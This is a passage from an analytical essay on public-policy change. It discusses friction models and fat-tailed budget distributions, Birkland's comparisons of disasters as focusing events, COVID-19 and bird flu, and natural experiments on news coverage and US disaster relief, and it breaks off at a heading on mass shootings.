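In this version C changes with the strength of the signal, holding back the response to weak signals and amplifying the response to strong ones. The simulations use a cubic function for the whole curve, R = bS³, where S is the signal and R is the response. If b is 1, a signal of 0.5 brings a response of 0.125, and a signal of 2 brings a response of 8.

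They cubed the signals once to represent the limits of human attention and again to represent institutional rules. A bell curve of signals became strongly leptokurtic after the first step and far more so after the second. They concede that the choice of a cube is arbitrary. When they replaced the first cube with a square root, to represent people who over-react to weak signals and then level off, the tails after that step were thinner than those of a bell curve. Their result requires a curve that bends upwards, and they argue that the American constitution supplies one because its framers built in delay. A bill on AI faces the same veto points as one on oil spills.

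A second simulation, designed with the political scientist James Stimson, adds time. In each of a million periods, the system receives a random signal drawn from a bell curve. If the signal passes a threshold, the system responds in full. Otherwise it responds only in part, and the rest carries over to the next period. Pressure can therefore build up, although an opposite signal can relieve it. The responses were leptokurtic whenever there was appreciable friction, and followed the bell curve of the signals when there was none.

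The size of the effect is less certain. For a threshold of 3 standard deviations and a partial response of 0.4, Jones and Baumgartner report a kurtosis of about 371, compared with 3 for a bell curve. A rough calculation from their printed rule gives a value closer to 10 or 15. The reported figure is close to what the system would produce if it ignored every signal below the threshold and carried nothing over. Both values are well above 3, so the direction of the result holds.

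### Measuring a fat tail

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. To calculate it, researchers take each value's distance from the mean, raise it to the fourth power, average the results and divide by the square of the variance:

K = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ (variance)²

A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, and higher values generally mean a sharper peak and fatter tails. In Jones and Baumgartner's first simulation, kurtosis was 2.94 for the index with equal weights and 5.65 for the one with lopsided weights. The kurtosis of the cubed signals reached 36 after one step and 977 after two.

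The fourth power makes the measure unstable because one extreme year can dominate the result. A single value ten standard deviations from the mean counts as much as 10,000 values at one standard deviation. Researchers therefore also report L-kurtosis, which uses the order of the values and doesn't raise them to a power. In effect, it sorts sets of four values and compares the gap between the highest and lowest with three times the gap between the middle two, then divides the result by the typical difference between two values. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.123, and the maximum is 1.

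American budget data show why L-kurtosis is useful. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009), report a kurtosis of 66 for federal budget authority, while Epp and Baumgartner report 468 for nearly the same categories over a slightly longer period. The L-kurtosis values, 0.48 and 0.62, are much closer. The results differ partly because the first study measured changes in each category's share of the total, while the second measured changes in the category's size.

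### What the budgets look like

The US Office of Management and Budget divides federal spending into more than sixty categories, such as space flight or disaster relief. Jones and Baumgartner took the budget authority for each category, the amount the law allows agencies to commit, and adjusted it for inflation. They then calculated each category's annual percentage change from 1947 to 2003 and put all the changes into one histogram.

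Unlike a bell curve, the distribution of annual budget changes has a tall, narrow peak, few moderate changes and very long tails. The peak contains the many categories that barely changed in a given year. The standard deviation of the raw changes was 343 percentage points, because some categories grew many times over in a single year. Jones and Baumgartner write that the incrementalists "got it right but told only half the story", since most budgets do change very little in most years.

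Other countries have similar budgets. In 2009 Jones, Baumgartner and eleven colleagues published *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, which covered national spending in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Denmark and Belgium, along with American states and Danish local governments. Every series followed a power law. This means that each doubling in the size of a change makes changes at least that large rarer by the same factor:

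X = k × s^(−β)

X is the share of changes of at least size s, k is a constant, and β sets how quickly large changes become rare. Baumgartner and Epp estimate β at about 1.18 for increases in American federal spending in *Explaining Punctuations* (2013). At that value, increases of at least 100 per cent are a little less than half as common as increases of at least 50 per cent. On a bell curve, by comparison, changes of more than four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than changes of more than two.

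The slope for cuts was steeper, at about 1.30, so very large cuts were rarer than very large increases. Jones and Baumgartner think governments take up new subjects faster than they drop old ones because agencies and their clients defend existing budgets.

The "law" describes how budget changes are distributed without establishing the cause. A study of French spending back to 1820 found nearly as much kurtosis after excluding the years of war and foreign occupation, which suggests that war, an obvious candidate, explains little of it in France.

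### Does friction rise from stage to stage?

If friction causes the fat tails, they should be fatter where decisions are harder to make. Baumgartner and colleagues tested this with 32 series from the United States, Belgium and Denmark, covering several stages of the policy process. Inputs, such as election results and news stories, should face little friction. Bills, hearings, parliamentary questions and laws should face more, and budgets should face the most. The three countries have different constitutions, so a pattern found in all of them would be hard to attribute to American institutions.

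None of the 32 series followed a normal curve, and budgets had by far the fattest tails in all three countries. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the stage of the process matters more than the country. The table gives simple averages of the L-kurtosis values they list, with 0.25 for Danish radio news in place of the printed .025. The printed value appears to be a misprint, since the same series has a kurtosis of 18.

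| Average L-kurtosis (normal curve: 0.123) | United States | Belgium | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: elections, news, demonstrations | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Policy process: bills, hearings, questions, laws | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Budgets | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

These averages support the claim that budgets are different more strongly than the claim that friction rises steadily. L-kurtosis rises a little from inputs to the policy process in Belgium and Denmark, but does not rise in the United States. Ordinary kurtosis does rise at that step in the American data, but Baumgartner and colleagues consider L-kurtosis more accurate. The Belgian figures also cover only about ten years of changes.

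The jump at the last stage is large enough to hold up despite these doubts, but friction may not be its cause. Budgets record amounts of money, while most of the other series count things such as bills or stories, and amounts may change more sharply than counts. A legislature can multiply a small programme's budget by twenty with one vote, but it cannot easily pass twenty times as many laws on one topic as it did the year before.

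### Other ways to get fat tails

Pooling alone can produce a leptokurtic histogram. In another invented example, every programme's annual changes follow a bell curve with the same centre, but the standard deviation is 4 percentage points for nine programmes in ten and 40 for the rest. When the changes are pooled, the steadier programmes form the peak and the volatile ones form the tails. The kurtosis is about 25, although no single programme has fat tails and nobody has over-reacted to anything.

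Jones and Baumgartner's appeal to the central limit theorem does not answer this objection. The theorem applies to sums and averages, in which bad news about one problem can cancel good news about another, but a pooled histogram counts each category's changes separately.

Examining budget categories separately gives a better reply. Baumgartner and Epp cite work by Christian Breunig and colleagues, who found that L-kurtosis within the American budget ranged from 0.2 for interest on the public debt to 0.6 for Medicare, the health programme for older people. In the Danish budget it ranged from nearly zero for welfare to 0.6 for waterways. Pooling different programmes cannot explain a fat tail within Medicare, but it may account for a good part of the overall shape. The Danish welfare figure also means that not every budget series has fat tails.

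The problems themselves can also change abruptly. Baumgartner and Epp compare the number of Americans over 55, which grows smoothly, with hurricane damage, which varies widely from year to year. A government that funded relief in exact proportion to storm damage would have a very uneven relief budget, and a researcher who saw only the budget might conclude that the government had over-reacted. Revenue can jump as well. American states generally have to balance their budgets, and the L-kurtosis of their revenue ranged from 0.41 in South Carolina to 0.98 in Connecticut, so some jumps in state spending may reflect jumps in revenue.

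Comparing stages within a country partly deals with this problem, because elections, laws and budgets all respond to the same society. Volatile problems should affect all three, yet only budgets stand out so clearly. But each budget category has its own inputs, and researchers have measured few of them.

Imitation is another possible cause, and it produces much the same distribution as friction. Politicians and journalists copy one another, so a subject can suddenly gain attention without pressure having built up beforehand. Baumgartner and colleagues found fat tails in news coverage, where editors face almost no institutional barriers to switching subjects, and they accept that friction is "only part of the story".

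A leptokurtic distribution of budget changes is therefore evidence against simple incrementalism, but it doesn't show which mechanism is at work instead. To find out, researchers would have to watch officials at work and record which indicators they use. Baumgartner and Epp wrote in 2013 that they knew of no such studies and called this probably the most significant gap in the research.

### Budget categories and jumps that do not last

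The results may also depend on how accountants divide up the budget. A small category can double when very little money is added, and moving a programme from one category to another can look like two policy changes even though policy has not changed. Peter John and Shaun Bevan examined large shifts in the British government's legislative agenda from 1911 to 2008. Epp and Baumgartner report that about half of these shifts were either procedural adjustments or changes that attracted almost no public attention, which is a problem for the theory that attention drives large changes.

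Epp and Baumgartner ran similar checks on American budget authority from 1947 to 2012. They defined a punctuation as any of the 3,831 annual changes that fell in the top or bottom tenth, and measured how many were soon reversed. The share was 17 per cent when they counted only reversals of at least 90 per cent of the change within a year, and about 54 per cent when they counted reversals of at least 10 per cent within three years. Under their preferred definition, a reversal of at least half the change within four years, 279 of 726 punctuations were temporary.

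Disaster relief had 37 punctuations, more than any other category, and 17 of them were temporary. Social Security, the federal pension programme, had one punctuation in the whole period. Space flight was closer to what the theory describes. Its budget rose sharply for the Apollo moon missions in the early 1960s and later fell, but never back to its pre-Apollo level.

They then removed categories to see whether the fat tails would disappear. L-kurtosis was 0.621 for the full budget, 0.560 without the nine categories that had the most temporary punctuations, and 0.632 without mandatory programmes, whose spending follows a legal formula. Their conclusion that the shape is "highly robust" is fair for these tests. The results also answer part of the pooling objection, since the fat tails remained after many of the most volatile programmes were removed.

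But all of these tests drop existing categories without redrawing the boundaries between them. If the accountants had split large programmes or merged small ones, the number of extreme changes might have been different. The tests also don't change the finding that between a sixth and a half of the punctuations were short-lived, so anyone who reads the tail of the histogram as a count of lasting policy changes will overstate how often they happen.

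### Thermostats and proportionate response

Another line of research finds governments more responsive than all this suggests. Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model, which he set out in 1995 and later developed with Stuart Soroka, treats the public as someone who turns the heating up or down. In its simplest form:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy that people want, P is the level they have, and R is how much more or less they want. If spending rises towards the preferred level, the demand for more falls. Politicians adjust spending to follow R. Wlezien and Soroka found this pattern in several large areas of spending in the United States, Britain and Canada, most clearly in defence. Wlezien uses the word thermostat to describe a public that notices what the government does, whereas Baumgartner and Jones use it to describe a closed group of specialists resisting pressure.

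The two bodies of work contradict each other less than they seem to, and Wlezien and Soroka co-wrote the "general empirical law" paper. A thermostatic study estimates the average response to public opinion, usually in broad areas that voters have views about. The histogram shows the spread of spending changes, including those in dozens of narrow categories that most voters have never heard of. Spending can follow opinion on average even if some changes are far too small and others far too large.

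Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson offer some support for a middle position in the other half of *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. They compared the public's priorities in Gallup polls with several kinds of government activity and concluded that the two match more closely where friction is low. If so, hearings should track public concern better than statutes do. Thermostatic research still limits the theory, because it means that officials can be aware of a problem even when no crisis has drawn attention to it.

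### The theory does not say when

Critics also point out that the theory cannot predict when a particular policy will change. Baumgartner and colleagues would probably not dispute this, since they compare policy to earthquakes. Geologists know roughly how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones, and that friction between plates lets strain build up, but they cannot predict when the next earthquake will happen.

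Baumgartner and Epp found that punctuations in American budgets were about as common in a new president's first budget (10.12 per cent of changes) as in all other years (10.04 per cent). They also found no clear trend across a president's years in office. For Britain, they cite Will Jennings and Peter John, who found that the speech opening Parliament was somewhat more likely to depart sharply from the previous year's when a new prime minister had just won an election. However, only six of the 27 largest changes in the priorities announced in these speeches came in the first year of a new government.

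In Epp and Baumgartner's statistical model, each additional agency that shared responsibility for a category raised the odds of a punctuation by about 4 per cent. The number of agencies ran from 1 to 27, so the odds nearly tripled across that range. Greater polarisation between the parties in the House of Representatives lowered the odds. Epp and Baumgartner write that the most polarised Houses were about 90 per cent less likely to see a major shift than the least polarised, although the odds ratio they report implies a fall of about two-thirds. The full model left nearly all of the variation in when and where budgets jump unexplained, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of explanatory power) of only 0.04.

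## Case histories of disasters that did and did not change policy

Budget statistics explain very little about when a policy changes suddenly. Case histories can follow the people involved from the event through the hearings to the outcome, whether or not a law is passed. Birkland's *After Disaster* was the first systematic comparison of this kind, covering earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States.

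### How Birkland compared four kinds of disaster

Birkland wanted to know why some disasters get more attention than others. Besides the damage an event did and the number of people it affected, Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a set of lecture slides, lists three explanations that he tested:

- how much the news media covered the event
- how many groups and experts came forward to discuss it
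- their attitude to existing policy, which he calls tone

He also recorded what witnesses at congressional hearings talked about, and whether they mentioned a particular disaster.

Birkland expected that, in a democracy, an event that affects many people would put more pressure on elected officials than one that affects few. Reda's *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy* quotes him as finding, to his surprise, that this was "not to be the case".

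The model also worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes, and tone mattered more for earthquakes. Birkland attributes this to greater political conflict over earthquakes. People disagreed about earthquake policy and came to Congress to argue about it, whereas few did so for hurricanes.

### Earthquakes and hurricanes

When witnesses at congressional hearings mentioned a particular earthquake or hurricane, they mostly talked about disaster relief. When they mentioned no particular event, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal programme to reduce the damage from future earthquakes. Earthquake specialists therefore had a subject to discuss with Congress that did not depend on the latest disaster.

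It took decades to build a group of earthquake specialists in the United States. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, business boosters denied that the region had a problem, but scientists founded the Seismological Society of America the same year. The boosters tried denial again after an earthquake in Santa Barbara in 1925. Denial was harder in 1933, when the Long Beach earthquake damaged Los Angeles, and California passed a law requiring stronger school buildings. Structural engineering then became its own discipline, partly through research on the effects of nuclear blasts. The Alaska earthquake of 1964 led to a huge study by the National Academy of Sciences and to the first ideas for a national policy. By the mid-1970s the cause had well-placed supporters, including Senator Alan Cranston and Frank Press, who became President Carter's science adviser. Congress passed the National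 Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977.

California did much more. Birkland links these state measures to particular earthquakes:

| Earthquake | Measures that followed |
|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Field Act on school buildings and Riley Act (1933) |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Fault-zone mapping (1972), hospital safety (1973), a state Seismic Safety Commission (1975) |
| Coalinga, 1983 | Law on unreinforced masonry buildings (1986) |
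| Mexico City, 1985 | California Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act and a law on essential-services buildings (1986) |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Bonds to strengthen public buildings and hazard mapping (1990) |
| Northridge, 1994 | Hospital retrofit programme (1994) |

Two of these measures came three or four years after the earthquake, outside the two-year period in which Birkland usually looks for effects. California also acted in response to an earthquake in Mexico. Specialists who already have proposals can use a disaster that happened somewhere else or that most people have stopped thinking about.

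Birkland found no advocacy coalition on hurricanes, meaning no lasting alliance of groups and experts pressing for a shared policy. Meteorologists studied the storms, and politicians handed out federal money afterwards. Congress did not create a programme on wind damage until 2004, 27 years after the earthquake law.

Hurricane Andrew, which devastated southern Dade County, Florida, in 1992, was the main exception. It exposed shoddy construction, poor enforcement of the building code and insurers who could not absorb losses on that scale. Florida revised the South Florida Building Code and set up a hurricane catastrophe fund. In 1999 it added a loss-mitigation programme worth $10 million a year. According to Birkland's slides, no other hurricane influenced state policy as much as the earthquakes did. Reda, summarising the 1997 book, also counts Camille in 1969 and Hugo in 1989 as catalysts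 for change, so the number of exceptions depends on how large a change must be to count.

The experts probably made a difference, but Birkland's own list of contrasts contains several other possible causes. An earthquake comes without warning, so the only protection is to prepare buildings in advance, whereas people can flee a hurricane. Large earthquakes had repeatedly hit one state, while hurricane damage was scattered. Engineers can strengthen a building without upsetting many people, but protecting a coast often means telling landowners where they may not build. With only two kinds of natural disaster to compare, nobody can separate the effect of the experts from the effects of these differences. The earthquakes also helped create the experts, as the founding date of the Seismological Society suggests.

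Birkland describes natural-disaster policy as "policy without publics", a term from the political scientist Peter May. Ordinary voters do not campaign for seismic standards. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland notes that professionals know about the earthquake threat outside California, but the public in those areas is much less aware of it. Where the public is not involved, progress depends heavily on whether specialists have organised.

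### Exxon Valdez

Oil spills arouse public concern, at least when people can see the damage. The Exxon Valdez spill covered birds, sea mammals and rocky beaches with oil in a place that many Americans considered untouched wilderness. By 1989 broadcasters could send live pictures from Alaska to the rest of the country. Birkland argues that the setting made the spill more shocking than it would have been in an industrial area, where people might have seen it as further harm to an already damaged environment.

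The pictures also affected who wanted to testify before Congress. Members of environmental groups testified more often after the spill and were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they discussed oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the Exxon Valdez. Birkland's slides list some of the explanations that circulated after the wreck, including an act of God, an allegedly drunk captain and government interference, none of which would have required Congress to change the rules for the whole industry.

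*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) reports that after an event, groups in more than one policy field often try either to expand an issue or to contain it. After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, the oil companies failed to contain the issue, partly because their opponents had pictures of dead otters.

Congress already had a bill to work from, and the wreck made further delay over state liability laws hard to defend. The final Act also went beyond liability. DeLeo and colleagues credit it with substantially changing how the country prevents and responds to spills. For example, it required new tankers to have double hulls. Kingdon's idea that a disaster needs an "accompaniment" fits the liability provisions well, since they were already prepared. The prevention measures suggest that an event can also lead lawmakers to expand a bill written for a narrower purpose.

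It is uncertain how much of this was due to the pictures. Birkland wonders whether the spill would have had the same influence twenty years earlier, when images were harder to send. But in 1969 an oil platform blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and Matejova, in *Silver Linings*, counts that spill among the most influential in recent history. Santa Barbara is much closer to television studios than Prince William Sound is, so images could have mattered in both cases even though they were harder to send in 1969.

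The amount of oil spilled does not explain the response either. BP's 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico released more than 200 million gallons, about 20 times as much as the Exxon Valdez. Hoffbauer and Ramos (2014) write that the news media, environmental groups and government did not engage widely with it at first, and that much of the later attention focused on its economic and legal consequences rather than the environmental damage.

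### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant, and some of its fuel melted. Many people consider this the most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant. It meets Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event because it was sudden and rare and raised the possibility of much greater harm. Yet it did no visible damage outside the plant and, by all accounts, killed nobody. Birkland found that its results were less concrete than those of the Exxon Valdez spill.

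Representatives of the nuclear industry were much more willing than those of the oil industry to appear before Congress and talk about the accident. They could present it as a success because the plant's several layers of safety systems, an approach engineers call defence in depth, had prevented a disaster. Opponents could reply that a partial meltdown was hardly a success. Because there were no deaths or visible damage to the landscape to point to, neither side could force the other to accept its account.

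Oil executives could not plausibly have said that the system worked in Prince William Sound. Invisible harm matters partly because it lets people argue either that the system worked or that it failed. Nuclear power was also already a polarised issue. The accident gave supporters and opponents another reason for their existing views and did not bring them closer to a bill that both could accept.

A third explanation is that much of the change had already happened. Baumgartner and Jones date the collapse of the American nuclear policy monopoly to 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, and a single joint committee of Congress had run nuclear policy. Several congressional committees and a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took their place. People often say that Three Mile Island killed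 the American nuclear industry, and by the early 1980s utilities did have plans for far fewer new plants. In 1983 the Washington Public Power Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in the country's history.

If Baumgartner and Jones are right, the accident led to little legislation partly because opponents had already won the main institutional fight. This explanation differs from the one based on invisible harm. The two cases also differ in visibility, polarisation, the bills that were ready and the earlier reforms, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

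### COVID-19 as the hard case

COVID-19 killed far more people than any event in Birkland's study, but DeLeo and colleagues concluded that it does not fit his definition. Their timeline strongly supports their view that it was not sudden. China reported a cluster of respiratory infections on 31 December 2019, the United States reported its first case on 20 January, and the first known community spread in the country came in late February. The evidence that officials knew before the public is weaker, because the *New York Times* ran its first story on 6 January, six days after the Chinese report. Most Americans probably paid little attention until coverage became widespread in February and March. Officials and the public therefore differed less in what information they could get than in how seriously they took it, although DeLeo and colleagues also cite reporting that President Trump knew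 early on how dangerous the virus was and played it down.

The harm was global, but it fell most heavily on older people and on Black, Hispanic and Native Americans. These groups are arguably "communities of interest" in Birkland's sense, but so many people were at risk that the criterion would exclude hardly anyone.

To compare the COVID-19 pandemic with earlier outbreaks, DeLeo and colleagues first ran their model without COVID-19. An increase of about 39,500 cases of the other diseases was associated with roughly 26 per cent more entries in the *Congressional Record* and 48 per cent more stories in the *New York Times*. The increases in entries and stories for COVID-19 were much larger, but they were associated with an increase of 1.7 million cases. These percentages are approximate at best.

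For SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people between 2002 and 2004, about 685 extra cases were associated with a 16 per cent rise in congressional entries, although that estimate is only weakly significant. Going by the coefficients, one SARS case was associated with more than 500 times as much growth in congressional attention as one COVID-19 case. A legislature can only discuss one subject so much, and the early cases of a new disease are more newsworthy than later ones, so the gap does not mean that Congress cared less about COVID-19.

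Congress responded quickly to COVID-19. Members introduced an $8.3 billion emergency funding bill on 4 March 2020, and it became law two days later. The CARES Act, which provided $2 trillion in economic relief, became law on 27 March. DeLeo and colleagues count eleven federal laws on COVID-19 by the third quarter of the year, covering subjects from unemployment benefits to leases for military families.

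None of the eleven laws tried to prevent the next pandemic. Most put money into existing programmes or relaxed their rules, which does not require Congress to agree on why the disaster happened. DeLeo and colleagues found one clear instance of learning, which concerned relief rather than pandemic prevention. Small businesses complained that a new loan scheme limited how much they could spend on overheads as opposed to wages, and Congress loosened the terms in June.

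Unlike an oil spill in Alaska, the pandemic also disrupted the work of Congress, which was supposed to learn from the disaster. Members worked from home between March and June 2020 and returned for only three series of votes, all on COVID-19. Committees held hearings partly by video, and members voted in small groups over several hours. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that this made it harder for members to exchange ideas and build the relationships that major reforms need.

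Their account covers only the first months of a long crisis, and they expected reform to follow once the pandemic receded. Even so, it shows that COVID-19 had an enormous effect on attention and spending while the rules for preventing such an event changed little. The Exxon Valdez case does not separate a disaster's effect on attention and spending from its effect on the rules.

### Bird flu and acting before a disaster

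Governments sometimes prepare for a problem before it does much harm. DeLeo calls this anticipatory policymaking, and one of his cases is H5N1 bird flu. The strain broke out in Southeast Asia in 2003 and never infected more than 120 people in a year. It attracted worldwide attention in 2005, and early in 2006 people caught it from birds in Turkey and Europe.

According to DeLeo's research, the threat of a flu pandemic led American policymakers to revisit how the government organises its response to public health emergencies, although there was no pandemic at the time. They also revisited the liability laws that govern how companies make and distribute vaccines.

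Ebola outbreaks between 1995 and 2020, excluding the 2014 epidemic, infected more than 5,000 people altogether and had no clear effect on the congressional agenda. Bird flu infected far fewer people but had a significant effect. It worried officials because each human infection with H5N1 was a sign that the virus might change into a form that spreads easily between people and could reach the United States. The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s mostly stayed in one region, so American officials could treat them as a problem for other countries.

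An indicator can therefore prompt policy change, as a disaster can, when specialists can explain what larger harm it is an early sign of and the people in charge believe that harm could reach them. It also helped that the cases accumulated slowly, over several years. By contrast, the swine flu of 2009 spread within months, and Congress debated the Obama administration's response at length but mostly passed funding for vaccines.

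The action on bird flu had limits. DeLeo and colleagues expect this kind of policymaking to produce preparations for a hazard rather than the deeper changes that might avoid it. Bird flu was also not entirely free of focusing events. SARS had caused a short, sharp scare in 2003, and Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in August 2005, the year bird flu became a worldwide concern. Officials who had just watched the government mishandle one emergency had good reason to check its plans for another. The indicator was necessary to direct their attention to influenza, but it may not have been enough alone.

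### Creeping crises

Other slow problems repeatedly get attention without a full response. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the crisis researchers Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard call such a problem a creeping crisis, which they define as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and is preceded by smaller warning events. By their definition, political attention to the threat also varies, and the authorities only partly address it.

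Antibiotic resistance is one of their examples. When a patient takes an antibiotic, the bacteria that survive can multiply, so the drugs gradually stop working as people keep using them. The problem has no clear starting date. Its victims are spread over many hospitals and years, and a family may know only that a relative died of an infection after an operation.

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, describe creeping crises as resisting comprehensive responses "despite periodic public attention". In the early stages of Downs's cycle, by contrast, the public has not yet noticed the problem. People have heard of drug-resistant bacteria, and may be alarmed for a week when a report comes out, but nothing forces a decision that week. In the Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021), Ekengren argues that existing ideas about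 crisis preparedness have not helped governments act early against such threats.

The bird flu case suggests that early action is possible, but the definition of a creeping crisis makes it hard to learn from such successes. If the term covers only threats that authorities handle inadequately, a collection of creeping crises will contain only failures and cannot show how often governments fail with slow problems. Applying the label to AI acceleration would create the same difficulty.

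### The choice of cases and the missing comparison

Studies of disasters are biased towards those that changed something, because researchers usually start from them. Matejova chose three of the most influential oil spills, and Birkland's table of earthquakes lists only those associated with a law or programme. Hoffbauer and Ramos point out that oil spills are far more common than people think and that most gain little attention.

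Suppose that a country had 100 large spills and passed a new law after ten of them. Television showed pictures of dying birds after all ten, but also after 81 of the other 90, so a spill with such pictures led to a law only 11 per cent of the time. A researcher who studied only the ten spills that led to laws might conclude that the pictures caused the laws. To discover how rarely laws followed the pictures, the researcher would also have to study the other 90 spills, which get far less attention in books.

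Birkland's comparison of disasters is better than most because it includes hurricanes and Three Mile Island as well as disasters famous for changing policy, and it uses the same measures for all of them. However, he chose four fields in which disasters are prominent, so his results do not show how often events in other fields have no effect.

Adding cases of disasters that did not change policy would still not show what an event caused, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Congress might have passed an oil-spill law in 1991 or 1992 anyway, since the House had passed versions in five Congresses, or the disagreement over state laws might have gone on for another fourteen years. In the nuclear case, someone who started the story in 1979 could easily make the mistake of crediting Three Mile Island with a decline that was under way by 1974.

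Matejova reasonably counters that scholars focus so heavily on structural conditions, such as existing institutions, that they give too little causal weight to the disasters themselves. After all, fourteen years of committee work on oil spills had not produced a law.

Following a whole field for decades can reduce the problem. *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015) proposes such a study of hurricanes and earthquakes, which would include series of events that led to no policy change. The paper is a research plan without results, but it gives a good reason for the approach. Many of the aviation security measures that Congress adopted after September 11 came out of debates over two earlier disasters, the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA flight 800 in 1996. A study of September 11 alone would credit one event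 with ideas that had accumulated over more than a decade.

Even a study of the United States over decades would cover only one country. It would be better to compare places that a disaster hit with similar places that it happened to miss, but that requires many more cases than a historian can describe.

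## Natural experiments, cross-national data and field experiments

With hundreds of cases, researchers can compare those where an event happened by chance with those where it did not, which a single case history does not allow. They can then estimate how much an event raises attention and how much it raises the number of laws passed, and compare the two effects.

### Disasters during the Olympics

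In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine shootings, a student wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television covered the attack but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less competing news. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief.

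Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, asked whether this pair of storms was typical. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would have misled them. Worse disasters get more coverage and more relief, so the two would be correlated even if coverage had no effect on relief. Politicians may also draw reporters to a cause they have already taken up, as some did before television networks began covering the crisis in Somalia in 1992.

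They therefore looked for things that change how much a disaster appears in the news but are unrelated to how badly its victims need help. One was the Olympic Games, which took up 3.6 network news stories on an average day of competition. The other was "news pressure", the number of minutes the evening broadcasts gave to their top three segments, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, those segments together took up an average of 16.5 minutes of a half-hour broadcast, and NBC covered nothing else.

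Their data cover 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first American agency on the scene, gave relief in 19 per cent of them, and the networks covered about 10 per cent. With country, type of disaster, year and month held constant, a disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Games needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

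If the Games affect relief only through the news, dividing the drop in relief by the drop in coverage gives the effect of coverage on relief. Using both measures, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a news story raises the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points. This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which the networks cover when there is little other news. The United States would have sent relief after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami even without network coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

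The 68-point estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is 25 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 117, although a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. With the Olympics as the only measure, the estimate is 110 points, so the Games reduced relief by more than they reduced coverage. This may be due to chance, but the Games might also distract officials or crowd disasters out of newspapers, which are not in the data. Eisensee and Strömberg checked for distraction by dropping the politically charged Summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, and the effect on relief was just as strong. There is therefore good evidence that coverage influences relief, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect.

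They also could not tell why officials responded. Viewers might have lobbied for relief, politicians might have wanted good publicity, or officials might have taken the coverage as a sign of what Americans cared about. An experiment on the American press supports the first step in such explanations, that news coverage prompts public discussion. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, researchers persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times. Over a week, Twitter discussion of the broad policy area rose by a total of about 62.7 per cent of a normal day's volume, or roughly 9 per cent a day, which is still a lot for a few small outlets.

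The relief decision was also unusually easy, and attention can lead to action quickly when one person decides and the sum is small. A single ambassador could declare a disaster, and until 2002 the declaration released no more than $25,000 at first.

### Slow disasters and the evening news

The same data show how television covers slow-moving disasters. The death figures here are averages over the disasters with a recorded death count.

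| Type of disaster | Covered by network news | Received US relief | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | around 30% | 27% | 853 |
| Earthquake | around 30% | 21% | 1,522 |
| Drought | under 5% | 30% | 18,657 |
| Food shortage | under 5% | 13% | 4,293 |
| Epidemic | under 5% | 12% | 249 |

Eisensee and Strömberg calculate that for every person a volcano kills, almost 39,000 people would have to die in a food shortage to get the same expected coverage. That ratio rests on only 38 food shortages and should not be taken literally, but the bias is plain enough. They conclude that television moves relief towards victims of earthquakes and volcanoes and away from people suffering from droughts, epidemics and hunger.

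The table also shows that droughts received relief more often than earthquakes did. Even if every televised drought got relief, at least five in six of the droughts that received it never appeared on the evening news. Droughts affected far more people on average, so the need was greater, and more coverage might have raised their relief rate further. Still, officials must usually have learned about droughts in some other way. A slow disaster can evidently get a response without television when an agency already exists to provide one and the decision commits little money.

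Eisensee and Strömberg also found that the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. This is the opposite of what they were testing for, "disaster fatigue", the idea that a second disaster soon after the first bores people. The result fits Kingdon's remark that a second event makes the first look like part of a trend. It does not rule out the numbing that may have followed the COVID-19 pandemic, since that would develop over years.

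### Mass shootings and gun laws

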